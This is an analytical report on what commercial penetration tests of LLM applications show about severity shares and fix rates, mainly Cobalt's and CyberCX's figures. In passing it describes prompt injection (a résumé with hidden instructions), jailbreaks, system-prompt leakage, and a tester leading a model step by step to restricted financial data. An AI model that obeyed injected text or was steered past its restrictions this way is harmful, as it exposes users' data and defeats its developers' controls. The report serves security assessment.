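# What commercial penetration tests of LLM applications report about severity and fix rates

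## What a penetration test of an LLM application counts

In a penetration test, a company pays a security firm to attack the company's software, within an agreed scope and time limit, and report the weaknesses that the testers find. Several firms now sell such tests for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models behind chatbots and coding assistants, and a few publish totals from them. Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*, an April 2026 press release from the testing firm, put the share of "high-risk" findings at 32% for LLM applications and 12% for the firm's data as a whole. LLM applications may well be less secure than other software, but the percentages also depend on what clients ask testers to examine and what the testers record.

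In this report, an LLM application is software that passes user input or other data to a language model and uses the output. An engagement is one paid test. A finding is one weakness listed in a test report, and a serious finding is one the testers rated high or critical (Cobalt calls these "high-risk"). The serious share is the number of serious findings divided by the total number of findings.

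### From scoping to retest

An LLM application has several parts, and any of them can have a flaw, so the client and the testing firm must first agree which parts the testers may attack. In a retailer's support assistant, for example, the customer types a question into a web page, which sends it to the retailer's server through an API (an interface that lets one program call another). The server adds a system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which the customer does not see. It may also look up passages in the retailer's documents and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The model then answers, and it may also call tools, such as one that issues a refund.

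According to Cobalt's *Pentest Preparation Checklist*, the client for an LLM test states how many LLM features the test should cover, which model the application uses and for what, how the testers will access it, and what is in and out of scope. For a web test, the client counts the pages or routes that users can interact with and describes the user roles and their permissions. The size of an LLM test therefore depends on the number of model features rather than the size of the site. A larger scope costs more Cobalt credits, which gives clients a reason to limit it. Appsecco's *LLM Integration Security Testing* covers how the client collects inputs, retrieves documents, builds prompts and handles outputs, but excludes the model provider's infrastructure.

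Cobalt's *AI/LLM Methodologies* sets out what the testers do next. They first collect what a malicious outsider could learn, including user guides, API endpoints and published weaknesses of the particular model. Next they send the application ambiguous, leading and off-topic prompts, by hand and with scripts, and read the error messages. They work out what the application filters by using an intercepting proxy, a program that sits between browser and server and lets the tester alter each request. Finally, they try to make the model ignore its instructions, give up personal data or keys, call a tool that it should not call, or run up a large computing bill.

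The test produces a list of findings. Cobalt's *AI and LLM Pentest*, a page for prospective clients, shows one in full with the identifying details removed. In it, a chat application gives each logged-in user's browser temporary credentials for Amazon Web Services. The credentials were meant to allow only a few client-side operations, but they also gave access to the server's stored secrets and the configuration files of the company's AI agent. The entry lists the severity (critical), two category labels, a description, the affected resources, five steps to reproduce the attack, the impact and a suggested fix. The fix is to separate the browser's permissions from the server's, replace every exposed secret and search the logs for earlier abuse. Cobalt bases the severity on likelihood multiplied by impact, as its *Severity Levels* explains, and gives a score from a second, more technical system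 beside it.

Cobalt's *Finding States* defines the states a finding then passes through. It is Triaging while under review and Pending Fix once the testers have confirmed it. After repairing the flaw, the client can ask for a retest. The tester who reported the finding repeats the attack within seven days, according to Cobalt's *Remediate Findings*, and marks it Fixed if the attack no longer works. Retests are free for six or twelve months, depending on the client's tier, as long as the contract runs. The client can also mark a finding as Accepted Risk and leave it unrepaired, either because the risk is low or because it plans a non-technical remedy. Under the rules in Cobalt's *Pentest States*, a test can close either because retests showed the flaws were fixed or because the client accepted the findings.

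A finding is marked "Fixed" only when a tester has tried the attack again and failed. If the client never submits a repair for retesting, the finding stays open. Retesting is harder with language models because the same prompt may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) names this non-determinism in its subtitle as one of the places where the usual method goes wrong. If a tester repeats an injection twice without success, that is some evidence that the flaw is gone, but not proof.

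### How much of the application a test covers

Firms differ in what they include in an LLM test, and Cobalt alone offers three scopes. Its smallest test covers only prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's, and produces an automated report. The middle test, for applications without retrieval, adds the model's other weaknesses and the web and API components that interact directly with the model. The largest adds the retrieval system, checking whether an attacker can plant instructions in a document that the model will read and whether users can access documents they have no right to see. None of the three covers the rest of the website, for which Cobalt recommends adding its web and API tests.

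TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* describes a similarly limited service, which focuses on how the model interacts with web and API components. The firm offers it to fill gaps that a traditional penetration test might leave. NetSPI's *Securely incorporate LLM capabilities into your web-facing applications* lists web application testing and jailbreak testing (attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions) as separate services. A client who buys only the jailbreak tests will get a report that covers little beyond the model's behaviour.

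Other firms test more broadly. KoreLogic attacks web applications that contain LLMs with both traditional web techniques and LLM-specific ones, according to its *AI Security Testing*. Kroll also reviews all the cloud components in scope and gives the developers a questionnaire, according to its *Our AI Security Testing and AI Penetration Testing Approach*. A Kroll report would include misconfigured cloud storage, which a test of prompt injection alone could easily miss.

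LLM tests can also produce findings that a web test would not include. HackerOne's *H1 LLM Application Pentest* has 89 test cases in 12 domains, and AI safety is one of its newer topics. Cobalt's testers try to elicit factual errors, biased statements and harmful advice. Whether a chatbot's bad advice is a security weakness is debatable, but once a tester reports it, it counts in the denominator like any other finding.

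### Conventional and model-specific flaws

A conventional flaw is a weakness that also occurs in software without a model. Cobalt's sample finding is an example. The attack requires a login, an intercepted response and Amazon's command-line tool, but no prompt to the model. Cobalt labels the finding both as improper access control, from a general catalogue of software weaknesses, and as "Excessive Agency", a category for models that have more permissions or tools than their task needs. Yet the excess permissions belonged to the user's browser session, not to the model. A total of LLM findings would still include the finding as a critical one.

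A model-specific flaw exists because a language model interprets the input. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP, 2023), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a résumé. When a recruiter asks the model for a summary, the model reads the hidden text along with the rest and describes the candidate as excellent. This happens because models receive instructions and data as one stream of language and have no reliable way to separate them. Databases had a comparable problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field, but programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the data separately. OWASP sees no equally foolproof prevention inside a language model, and recommends limiting what the model can reach.

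Some findings are both conventional web flaws and LLM flaws. Suppose an attacker's prompt leads the model to include JavaScript in its answer, and the application puts the answer on a web page unchanged. The victim's browser then runs the script as part of the page. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes this attack. The result is cross-site scripting, one of the oldest flaws on the web, which the Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man's *Insecure Output Handling* places among "classic security issues". Developers have long fixed it by encoding the output so that the browser displays it as text. But the script came from a model, and a web tester who didn't think to ask the chatbot for JavaScript would have missed the flaw. One firm can reasonably file the finding as cross-site scripting and another as an LLM flaw, so any statistic on what share of the problems in LLM applications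 is new depends on that choice.

### The OWASP list and its three editions

Most firms sort LLM findings by the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a community list of risk categories. Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*. Contributors had written up 43 threats and chose ten of them by vote. The second edition, for 2025, came out in November 2024, and the third in August 2026.

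| Category (2026 name) | Rank in 2023 | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive Agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply Chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 3 (Training Data Poisoning) | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 4 (Model Denial of Service) | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 (Overreliance) | 9 | 7 |
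| Hidden Context Exposure | none | 7 (System Prompt Leakage) | 8 |
| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | none | 8 | 9 |
| Improper Output Handling | 2 (Insecure Output Handling) | 5 | 10 |
| Insecure Plugin Design | 7 | none | none |
| Model Theft | 10 | none | none |

The code LLM07 has thus stood for a badly built plugin, a leaked system prompt and a false statement, depending on the year. A careful analyst can correct for renumbering, but changes of scope are harder to correct for. In the 2023 edition, a direct prompt injection was one that "overwrites or reveals the underlying system prompt", so a chatbot that recited its instructions counted as prompt injection. The 2025 edition gave such leaks their own category, in response to what OWASP (2024) called high demand from the community. A firm that adopted the new list would have reported a smaller share of prompt injection findings even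 if its clients' applications had not changed. The 2026 edition then widened the leakage category. According to Meiri (2026) in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, hidden context may now include tool descriptions, user roles, retrieved policies and permission models.

Firms also adopt new editions of the OWASP list at different speeds. MDSec's *Large Language Models* still presents the 2023 categories, and KoreLogic uses several of the 2023 names. Cobalt's method follows the 2025 numbering, while Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) already advertises tests by the newest list. Some firms also don't test for every category. In 2024, Synack covered eight of the ten. Two firms' breakdowns by OWASP category are therefore comparable only if both firms name the edition they used and someone has re-examined the individual findings.

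A category's rank on the OWASP list also doesn't show how often paid testers will find it. The ranks in the first two editions came from expert judgment. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that for the third, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 were detailed enough to classify. Incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking and the expert vote for the rest. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped off the list. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to prevent it, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the risk is small.

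### Three units

Firms publish their results in at least three units, and press coverage tends to confuse them. Cobalt's 32% is a share of findings. A firm can instead report the share of engagements with at least one serious finding, or the share of applications with a given flaw, such as prompt injection.

The share of findings that are serious and the share of engagements with a serious finding can vary independently. If ten engagements produce 20 findings each, and ten of those 200 findings are serious, the serious share is 5% however the ten are distributed. If each engagement has one of them, 100% of engagements have a serious finding. If all ten are in one application, only 10% do.

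The share of applications with a given flaw is meaningful only if the testers looked for that flaw in every application in the denominator. Repeat tests can also inflate the count, because Cobalt lists a flaw still open from last year's test as Carried Over in the new test, and an analyst who adds up the reports would count it twice. Some published figures fit none of the three units. Kroll's *AI Security Testing* states that 80% of prompt injection vulnerabilities were high or medium risk. That figure covers only one category of vulnerability and includes medium ratings, so it is not comparable with Cobalt's 32%.

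The share of findings rated serious also rises when testers leave out minor findings, which bears directly on the contrast between 32% and 12%. Suppose an application has 25 weaknesses, 3 of them serious. A firm that tests the whole application and finds them all reports a serious share of 3 in 25, or 12%. Of the 22 lesser findings, 16 are hygiene issues in parts of the site unrelated to the model, such as missing security headers, overly detailed error messages and cookies without the recommended settings. A second firm tests only the model and the components that interact with it. It finds the same 3 serious weaknesses and the other 6 lesser ones, so it reports a serious share of 3 in 9, or 33%, even though the application is just as secure as before.

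The narrower test might even miss a serious weakness. If one of the 3 were in the account page, outside the scope, the second firm would report 2 serious weaknesses out of 8, or 25%. That is still about double the figure from the full test, even though the second firm would have found one fewer serious weakness.

The numbers in this example are invented, and they show only that scope could produce a gap as large as the one Cobalt reports. The most useful evidence on whether it did would be the number of serious findings per engagement, along with the scope and length of each test, because that number stays at 3 in the example when the 16 hygiene findings are dropped.

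## Cobalt's figures on severity and types of flaw, 2022 to 2026

Cobalt's clients book and follow their tests on the firm's online platform, which records each finding and the severity the tester gave it. For the annual *State of Pentesting* reports, Cobalt exports the metadata, removes anything that would identify a client, and gives the rest to the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that specialises in security data. Both companies call the analysis independent, which is fair for the counting. But the ratings come from Cobalt's own testers, and an analyst who sees only metadata can hardly judge whether a finding deserved a critical rating.

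Cobalt ran its first LLM penetration tests in 2022, according to its *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025). In a talk to OWASP's Los Angeles chapter, *State of Pentesting 2024*, Wong (2024) said that over 90% of the LLM tests in 2023 examined chatbots or copilots built into a software product. *The State of Pentesting Report 2024* (Cobalt, 2024) reports that demand for LLM tests grew significantly in 2024. Most of the LLM findings in the two later editions therefore probably date from 2024 or after.

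### The serious share in the 2025 and 2026 editions

In the Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) and *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026), 32% of findings from Cobalt's LLM tests were serious. Across all of Cobalt's tests, the share was 13% in the 2025 report and 12% in the 2026 report.

| Edition | Tests in the data | Period | Serious share, LLM tests | Serious share, all tests | Ratio |
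|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | more than 16,000 | ten years | 32% | 13% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | more than 16,500 | five years | 32% | 12% | 2.7 |

The figure for all tests combines web, API, mobile, network and cloud tests, so the ratio does not compare LLM applications with web applications alone. Cobalt also charts the share of findings rated serious in each industry, under a heading about "serious LLM vulnerabilities". The shares range from 8% in entertainment to 19.5% in the highest industry. They must cover all types of test, because they are all too low to average the 32% reported for LLM tests. LLM tests therefore have a higher share of serious findings than the tests in any industry on the chart.

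The drop from 13% to 12% probably has more to do with the period covered than with better software. Cobalt's product chief, Jason Lamar, writes in *Key takeaways from the State of Pentesting Report 2025* (2025) that the share of serious findings fell from 20% to 11% over ten years. The 2025 edition averaged over that decade, while the 2026 edition left out the early years, when the share was higher. All the LLM tests are from 2022 or later, so the fairest comparison is with other recent tests. Against 11%, the ratio would be about 2.9, so the long average makes the gap look slightly smaller than it is.

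Cobalt cites the second 32% as evidence that the first was not a fluke. In Cobalt's *The AI Pentesting Pulse* (2026), research director Joe Brinkley writes that the ratio has held for "two consecutive years" and that this rules out a "first-year artifact of novelty or inexperience". Cobalt's *AI and Pentesting Pulse Report 2026* (2026) repeats the claim. The same result in two separate years would be good evidence, but unless Cyentia counted only the latest year for the second LLM figure, that figure includes nearly all the findings behind the first. A footnote in the 2025 LLM report shows that its figure pools all the LLM tests from 2022 to 2025, and the 2026 edition covers five years, starting before the first LLM test.

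How much the second figure adds depends on how many of its findings are new. Each published 32% could be between 31.5% and 32.5% before rounding. If half of the findings in the 2026 pool are new, between 30.5% and 33.5% of the new ones must be serious, which would confirm the earlier result fairly well. If only a fifth are new, the serious share of the new ones could be between 27.5% and 36.5%.

The overlap may be even larger than the dates suggest. Cobalt ran 3,100 tests in 2022 and 4,068 in 2023, and by early 2025 Lamar said it was running over 5,000 a year. A five-year period ending in December 2025 would therefore include more than 17,000 tests from its last four years. But Cobalt's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) gives a total of just over 16,500. Either the period ended earlier, and so would include fewer new LLM tests, or Cyentia excluded some tests.

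### What testers found in 2024

SQL injection, a flaw that doesn't require a language model, was the most common finding in Cobalt's LLM tests in 2024, at 19.4% of findings. Insecure output handling followed at 14.5%, then prompt injection at 11.5% and stored cross-site scripting, in which the site saves an attacker's script and serves it to other users, at 9.7%. The last three categories in the chart are model denial of service (5.5%), sensitive information disclosure (4.2%) and overreliance (2.4%), the old OWASP name for trusting a model's false statements.

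*Beyond the Scan*, SecurityCareers.help's summary of the 2025 edition, mistakenly attributes the 19.4% to insecure output handling and puts prompt injection at 9.7%. Cobalt's own text names SQL injection as the most common finding, and the firm's technology chief, Gunter Ollmann, gives the same figures for the top three in Cobalt's *The LLM Security Blind Spot*.

Findings with the same label can differ a lot in their consequences. Cobalt describes two cases of prompt injection. In one, testers got an AI tutor for schoolchildren to discuss human reproduction, which could embarrass the company. In the other, they got a fraud detection system at a financial technology firm to reveal personal data and the names of its database tables. The second case is also labeled sensitive information disclosure, so the category it counts toward depends on which label comes first. In a third case, filed under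 excessive agency, the model refused direct requests for restricted financial data, but the tester led it to the data through a series of harmless-looking intermediate steps.

The 19.4% for SQL injection also depends on how testers label their findings. Cobalt's *Secure Your AI & LLM-Enabled Assets* (2024) lists getting the model to execute an SQL query as a test under insecure output handling, but a tester could also file it as SQL injection. Some of the 19.4% may therefore have come through the chat window, though most readers of the chart will picture an ordinary form field.

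The seven types on the chart add up to 67% of the findings, which leaves 33% for types not shown. If these are the seven most common types, no other type can exceed 2.4%. The chart uses names from the 2023 OWASP list, and five of that list's ten categories appear on it. The other five could account for at most 12% of the findings, which leaves at least 21% for conventional flaws too rare to appear. SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting add another 29%, so about half or more of what Cobalt's testers found in LLM applications in 2024 carried a conventional label.

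SQL injection also affects the serious share, because testers rarely rate it low. Cobalt's report on its 2023 tests ranks the ten most common flaws in web applications. SQL injection made up only 6% of the records of those flaws, but 80% of the critical ones and almost none of the low or informational ones. If testers rated it serious every time they found it in an LLM application, and the serious share in 2024 was the same 32% as in the pool, SQL injection would account for 19.4 of the 32 percentage points. The serious share of other flaws would then be about 16%, not far above the 13% for all tests. If testers rated only four in five of the SQL injections serious, the share for other flaws would be about 20%.

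Both suppositions are rough, but they make it quite possible that most of the gap in 2024 came from SQL injection, one of the oldest flaws on the web, for which programmers have had a reliable fix for decades. If so, the 32% also rested heavily on a small number of findings. The smallest total that fits all seven percentages on the chart is 165 findings, 32 of them SQL injections. A few badly built applications could have contained most of those 32.

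### How many findings are behind the 2026 figures

For several categories in the 2026 data, Brinkley gives each category's share of all LLM findings and the percentage of its findings that were serious. He gives no counts, but each pair of rounded percentages narrows the range of possible counts.

The most useful figures for working out the total number of findings are those for sensitive information disclosure, which accounts for 6.2% of all findings, with 28% of them serious. The other percentages have one decimal place, so this is presumably 28.0%, and the smallest group that can produce it is 25 findings, 7 of them serious. If 25 findings are 6.2% of the total, the total must be between 401 and 406. In that range, only 402 fits the figures for prompt injection, which accounts for 37.6% of all findings, with 34.4% of them serious. The figures for the remaining types of flaw also fit 402.

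| Type of flaw | Share of LLM findings | Serious share | Findings if the total is 402 | Serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 37.6% | 34.4% | 151 | 52 |
| Insecure output handling | 10.2% | 24.4% | 41 | 10 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6.2% | 28% | 25 | 7 |
| Excessive agency | 4% | 37.5% | 16 | 6 |
| Insecure plugin design and model theft | 0.5% | 50% | 2 | 1 |
| All other findings (by subtraction) | 41.5% | 31% to 32% | 167 | 51 to 54 |
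| Total | 100% | 32% | 402 | 127 to 130 |

The smallest total that fits is 402, but 803 also fits, as do some larger totals, including every multiple of 402. Cobalt's resolution rate of 38.4% for high-risk LLM findings counts against 402. That total would imply between 127 and 130 high-risk findings, and no whole number of fixes out of any of those counts gives 38.4%. A total of 803 or 804 is consistent with the rate, because 98 fixes out of 255 high-risk findings gives 38.4%. A total of 402 could still be right if the breakdown by category covers only part of the data, such as the most recent year, while the resolution rate covers all five years. Brinkley calls his source "the Cobalt 2026 dataset" and does not give the period. The real number is therefore uncertain, but it is more likely to be in the hundreds than in the tens of thousands, as "16,500 pentests" might suggest.

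If the total is 402, the sampling error on 32% would be about 4.6 percentage points either way for independent findings. Findings from the same test are correlated, which makes the error larger. A tester who rates one injection as high will probably rate the next one in the same application as high, and a careless developer will leave several bad flaws in one application. The correction is to multiply the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of findings per test and ρ is the correlation between findings from the same test. According to SecurityCareers.help, the median Cobalt test has six findings, so 402 findings would come from fewer than 70 tests. With m = 6 and a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess, the variance doubles and the error grows to about 6.5 points.

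Even so, 25% is about twice 12%. Chance does not explain the gap between LLM tests and the rest.

Chance may well explain the differences between the categories. Brinkley sorts them into quadrants by frequency and severity, and puts sensitive information disclosure, with 28% of findings rated serious, in the "Danger Zone" and insecure output handling, with 24.4%, among the "Nuisances". The smallest counts that give these percentages are 7 of 25 and 10 of 41. With those counts, if a tester had rated just one of the seven disclosures as medium, the share would have fallen to 24% and the order would have reversed. For excessive agency, 6 serious findings out of 16 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 18% to 61%. Brinkley calls insecure plugin design and model theft "catastrophic when they land", but these data may contain only a single finding to support that. Only the figure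 for prompt injection is reasonably firm, and at 34.4% it is barely above the average for all LLM findings.

### Why the share of prompt injection tripled

Prompt injection made up 11.5% of the findings in 2024 and 37.6% in the 2026 data. If the 2026 data pool several years and include the 2024 findings, the increase was even larger. In that case, using the smallest totals for both, prompt injections were 19 of the 165 findings in 2024 and 132 of the other 237, or 56%. Either way, the increase is far outside sampling error.

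A new edition of the OWASP list does not explain the large shifts in the categories. Although Cobalt now describes its method in the terms of the 2025 edition, its 2026 data still use names from the 2023 edition, such as "Insecure Output Handling" and "Model Theft". Switching to the 2025 edition would also have lowered the share of prompt injection, but that share rose.

Testers may also have changed how they file findings under the same names, but this could explain only a small part of the 26-point rise in prompt injection. Cobalt's 2024 brief lists jailbreaks separately from prompt injection, while its annual report from the same year counts them as one. If jailbreaks had their own label in the 2024 chart, they made up no more than 2.4% of findings, since they are not among the top seven. Few findings could have moved from neighbouring categories either, because insecure output handling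 lost only about four points and sensitive information disclosure gained two.

A change in which tests clients order would fit much better. Cobalt recommends its smallest test for basic chat interfaces. It covers only prompt injection, so all its findings belong to one category. If the other tests still had the 2024 mix, that category's overall share would reach 37.6% once about 30% of all findings came from these small tests. The small tests would have to make up more than 30% of all tests, because a narrow test presumably produces fewer findings. This shift is plausible, since Wong mentioned that some clients had ordered tests for prompt injection alone as early as 2023. Cobalt could settle the question by publishing the mix separately for each of its three LLM tests.

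The applications may have changed too. Perhaps the 2024 sample happened to include several old web applications with a model added, and later clients had better-built ones. This would explain a fall in SQL injection, but not much of the rise in prompt injection. Without the SQL injection and stored cross-site scripting flaws, prompt injection would still make up only 16% of the 2024 findings. Among the model-specific flaws, testers reported fewer prompt injections than cases of insecure output handling in 2024, but almost four times as many in the 2026 data.

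Testers' growing skill is another possible explanation. In 2024 Cobalt had just over 30 testers with solid experience of language models, and they have had two more years to practise. Better testers would find more prompt injections in the same application, but to produce the whole change they would have to find between four and five times as many, relative to other flaws. The history also does not suggest steady learning. In Cobalt's 2023 tests, prompt injection was already among the three most common flaws in AI systems, along with model denial of service and leaked prompts. It then fell behind insecure output handling in 2024 before rising again. A changing mix of clients and tests would produce that pattern more easily than growing skill would.

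Insecure output handling fell from 14.5% to 10.2% in Cobalt's figures, which supports the explanations in which prompt injections were added to an otherwise stable mix. If nothing else had changed, the extra prompt injections would have diluted every other category by the same factor, about 0.7, and insecure output handling would have fallen to exactly 10.2%. Better testers and an order of many small tests would both have this effect, so the match is no evidence for one over the other, and with so few findings it could be a coincidence. Sensitive information disclosure should have shrunk to 3% but grew to 6.2%, perhaps because more of the later applications could look things up in company documents. The order of small tests seems the most likely main cause, with some contribution from the applications and the testers.

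By the same calculation, SQL injection would have fallen to about 14%, which would still make it the second most common flaw in the 2026 data, but Brinkley does not place it in any quadrant. He evidently still considers it a problem, since he writes that a web application with a model in it remains "fully susceptible to good old-fashioned SQL injection". Most likely, his quadrants cover only the OWASP categories, and the conventional flaws are among the 41.5% of findings he does not name.

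### The findings outside the named categories

Using the smallest total, 76 of the 235 findings in the named categories are serious, or 32%. The overall share is also 32%, so if both figures describe the same data, the unnamed findings must be serious about as often. In that case, flaws that exist only because of a language model are no more likely to be serious than the other flaws testers find in LLM applications.

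Some of the unnamed findings are not conventional flaws. Brinkley announces four quadrants but describes only three. The missing one, for rare and less severe flaws, probably contains the four OWASP categories he leaves out: training data poisoning, model denial of service, supply chain vulnerabilities and overreliance. He counts sensitive information disclosure, with 25 findings, as frequent, so a rare category should have no more than 24. The four would then have at most 96 findings, leaving at least 71 of the 167 unnamed findings for conventional flaws. If the four are less severe than average, as their quadrant implies, more than 31% of the conventional flaws must be serious to make up for it.

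That is at least two and a half times the 12% for Cobalt's tests as a whole, and it is hard to reconcile with the firm's own account. Brinkley calls the risk of LLM applications "additive, not substitutive", meaning that they have all the usual flaws plus some new ones. On the simplest reading of this, the unnamed findings would be serious at the usual rate of 12%. About 20 of them would then be serious, and the serious share of all LLM findings would be 24%. The published share is 32%, so something must be different about the conventional flaws too.

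SQL injection could explain a large part of the difference. At 14% of 402 findings, it would account for about 55. If testers rated nearly all of these serious, they would make up all the serious findings in the unnamed group, even if none of the group's other flaws were serious. In that case, the LLM applications would have more of the most serious type of conventional flaw, rather than worse versions of the flaws in ordinary web applications.

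A narrow scope could produce the same pattern by leaving out trivial findings, and Cobalt's 2023 table of common web flaws suggests how many there are. Six of its ten types are missing security headers, outdated software, weak encryption settings, pages that reveal which usernames exist, banners that reveal software versions, and forms that allow unlimited emails. These six made up 45% of the records in the table and none of the high or critical ones. If 45% of all web findings were of this sort, and a narrower test reported none of them, a 12% share of serious findings would rise to about 22% with no change in the application's security.

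Cobalt's two larger LLM tests include some web and API components, so testers will still report some missing headers and outdated software. The real effect is therefore probably smaller than ten points. SecurityCareers.help writes that Cobalt's AI tests find more vulnerabilities than any other type of test, which is some evidence that the tests are not narrow, since a narrow test should find fewer. But the page gives no number and also mislabeled the 2024 chart, so its claim may be a garbled version of the statement that AI tests have the highest share of serious findings.

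The scope effect would account for at most half of the gap between 12% and 32%. A surplus of SQL injections could explain much of the rest, as could testers rating the same flaw higher when a language model is involved. To separate these two explanations, one could compare how severely testers rate SQL injection, missing access control and cross-site scripting in LLM tests and in web tests. If the ratings match, the higher share of serious findings comes from which flaws testers find. If the ratings are higher in LLM tests, either the flaws do more damage there or testers apply a stricter standard.

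## CyberCX's comparison of AI tests with web application tests

CyberCX, an Australian and New Zealand security firm now part of the consultancy Accenture, counts tests, whereas Cobalt counts findings. In a May press release, CyberCX (2026) announced that half of its penetration tests of AI applications produced at least one severe finding, almost double the rate for web application tests. The release accompanied CyberCX's *2026 Hack Report* (2026), which draws on over 70,000 findings from more than 7,500 engagements for over 1,400 customers between 2023 and 2025.

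The website Shadow AI Watch and an unsigned summary of the report titled *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* (2026) both give the web rate as 26%. The rate for all types of assessment in 2025 was 29.0%, which CyberCX's *Your top questions answered about the 2026 Hack Report* defines as the proportion of engagements that resulted in severe findings. "AI" in these figures mostly means LLM applications, since CyberCX's *Artificial Intelligence Penetration Testing* describes a service that focuses on generative AI "such as large language models".

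### What counts as severe, and in which years

A severe finding is one that CyberCX's testers rated critical or high, the two grades that Cobalt calls high-risk. The press release describes it as a weakness that an attacker could have used to hack the organisation if they had found it first. In 2025, 7.3% of all assessments had a critical finding and 29.0% had a critical or high one, so in about three-quarters of the assessments with a severe finding, the worst was rated high. Neither summary splits the 50% for AI tests in this way.

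It is also unclear which years the 50% covers. CyberCX's executive director Liam O'Shannessy says in the release that the firm performed these tests "last year", which would mean 2025. But the 26% for web tests appears to be a three-year average. The *CyberCX 2026 Hack Report* summary gives yearly rates for internal network tests of 74.0%, 72.4% and 66.4%, which average to 71%, the rate in its table of services. External network tests follow the same pattern. If the AI figure is for 2025, the fair comparison is with the 2025 rate for web tests, 24.3%, which gives a ratio of 2.1 instead of 1.9. The difference is small, and most of the AI tests are probably recent anyway. In the report's section on AI, Dimitri Vedeneev writes that customers' conversations about testing AI went from a handful a year to daily within two years.

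### Rates for other services

| Service | What the testers attack | Tests with a severe finding |
|---|---|---|
| Active Directory assessment | Microsoft's directory of a company's accounts and permissions | 78% |
| Social engineering | Employees | 77% |
| DDoS assessment | A service's ability to withstand a flood of traffic | 75% |
| Internal network | The company network, from inside | 71% |
| Thick client | A program installed on the user's computer | 58% |
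| AI | Generative AI and the tools connected to it | 50% |
| External network | Systems that face the internet | 26% |
| Web application | Websites and web services | 26% |
| Mobile application | Phone apps | 16% |
| Azure configuration review | Settings in Microsoft's cloud | 14% |

The rate for AI tests is well above the rate for web application tests but not near the top. Ordinary desktop programs did worse, at 58%. The type of system tested evidently matters more than the client's industry, since rates vary far more between testing services than between industries, where they range from 22.0% in financial services to 37.5% in manufacturing and construction.

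Several of the services with high rates test whether a single defence holds. A social engineering test can produce a severe finding as soon as one employee gives in, and an AI test may be similar. CyberCX tells prospective clients that AI can be manipulated "in human-like ways" through persuasion and deception, and a tester whose first prompt fails can try another wording. Part of the gap between 50% and 26% could therefore come from the type of test, though CyberCX does not publish how many attempts its testers needed.

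Most of the rates in the table come from the unsigned summary, which contradicts CyberCX's press release on one industry. The release lists communications, media and technology among the industries with the lowest rates, but the summary puts that industry's rate at 34.0%, above the average. The release confirms the summary's figures for AI and social engineering.

### Why the rate depends on the number of findings

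The more findings a test produces, the likelier it is that at least one of them is severe. Suppose that each finding has the same chance p of being severe, independently of the others, and that a test produces n findings. The chance that none is severe is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each finding has a 10% chance of being severe, a test with 5 findings has a 41% chance of including at least one severe finding, and a test with 10 findings has a 65% chance. The second test's findings are no more severe on average, but a chart like CyberCX's would make the application it covers look much less secure.

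The formula also changes the size of the gaps. If each test had six findings, Cobalt's figures of 32% and 12% of findings rated serious would become 90% and 54% of tests with at least one serious finding. The ratio would fall from 2.7 to 1.7, so the two firms' ratios can't be used to check each other.

If p is the same for both kinds of test, AI tests would need to produce 2.3 times as many findings as web application tests to explain CyberCX's whole gap between 26% and 50% (the logarithm of 0.50 divided by the logarithm of 0.74), whatever the value of p. That is a large difference, but not an implausible one. CyberCX's AI test looks for both conventional and AI-specific threats, and it covers the model, its supporting infrastructure and the surrounding toolchain, including agents, APIs and the databases that a retrieval system fetches passages from. A web test of a small application could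 easily have fewer parts to attack. CyberCX says that testing an application or small environment can take a few days and testing a large, complex one can take weeks, but it does not give the average length of its AI tests.

Real findings are not independent, however. In 2024, CyberCX made 26,000 findings in about 2,500 engagements, and 2,500 of the findings were severe, according to Cyber Daily's *Pen-testing report*. With 10.4 findings per engagement and 9.6% of them severe, the formula predicts that 65% of engagements would have at least one severe finding, but only 32.7% did. Severe findings evidently cluster, with about three in each engagement that has any. (The unsigned summary gives an average of three to four per engagement, which must leave out the engagements without any.) When findings cluster, each extra finding raises the rate by less than the formula predicts, so AI tests would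 need more than 2.3 times as many findings to close the gap. A difference in length alone seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Clustering also makes it impossible to convert CyberCX's 50% into a serious share. If half of the AI tests have three severe findings each and the rest have none, the average is 1.5 per test. The serious share would be 15% if tests average ten findings and 30% if they average five, and both are consistent with what CyberCX has published.

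Leaving out trivial findings can't raise CyberCX's measure, the proportion of tests with a severe finding. In its external network tests, the two most common categories are problems with domain settings (30.6% of findings) and weak or outdated encryption (13.0%), which together account for less than 1% of severe findings. If testers stopped reporting both, the share of findings rated serious would rise by a factor of about 1.8, but the proportion of tests with a severe finding would stay the same. A narrow scope could therefore explain part of Cobalt's gap but none of CyberCX's, because testing less of an application can only lower the chance of finding something severe. The CyberCX figure is less detailed, but it is better evidence that AI tests find serious problems more often.

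### How many AI tests there were

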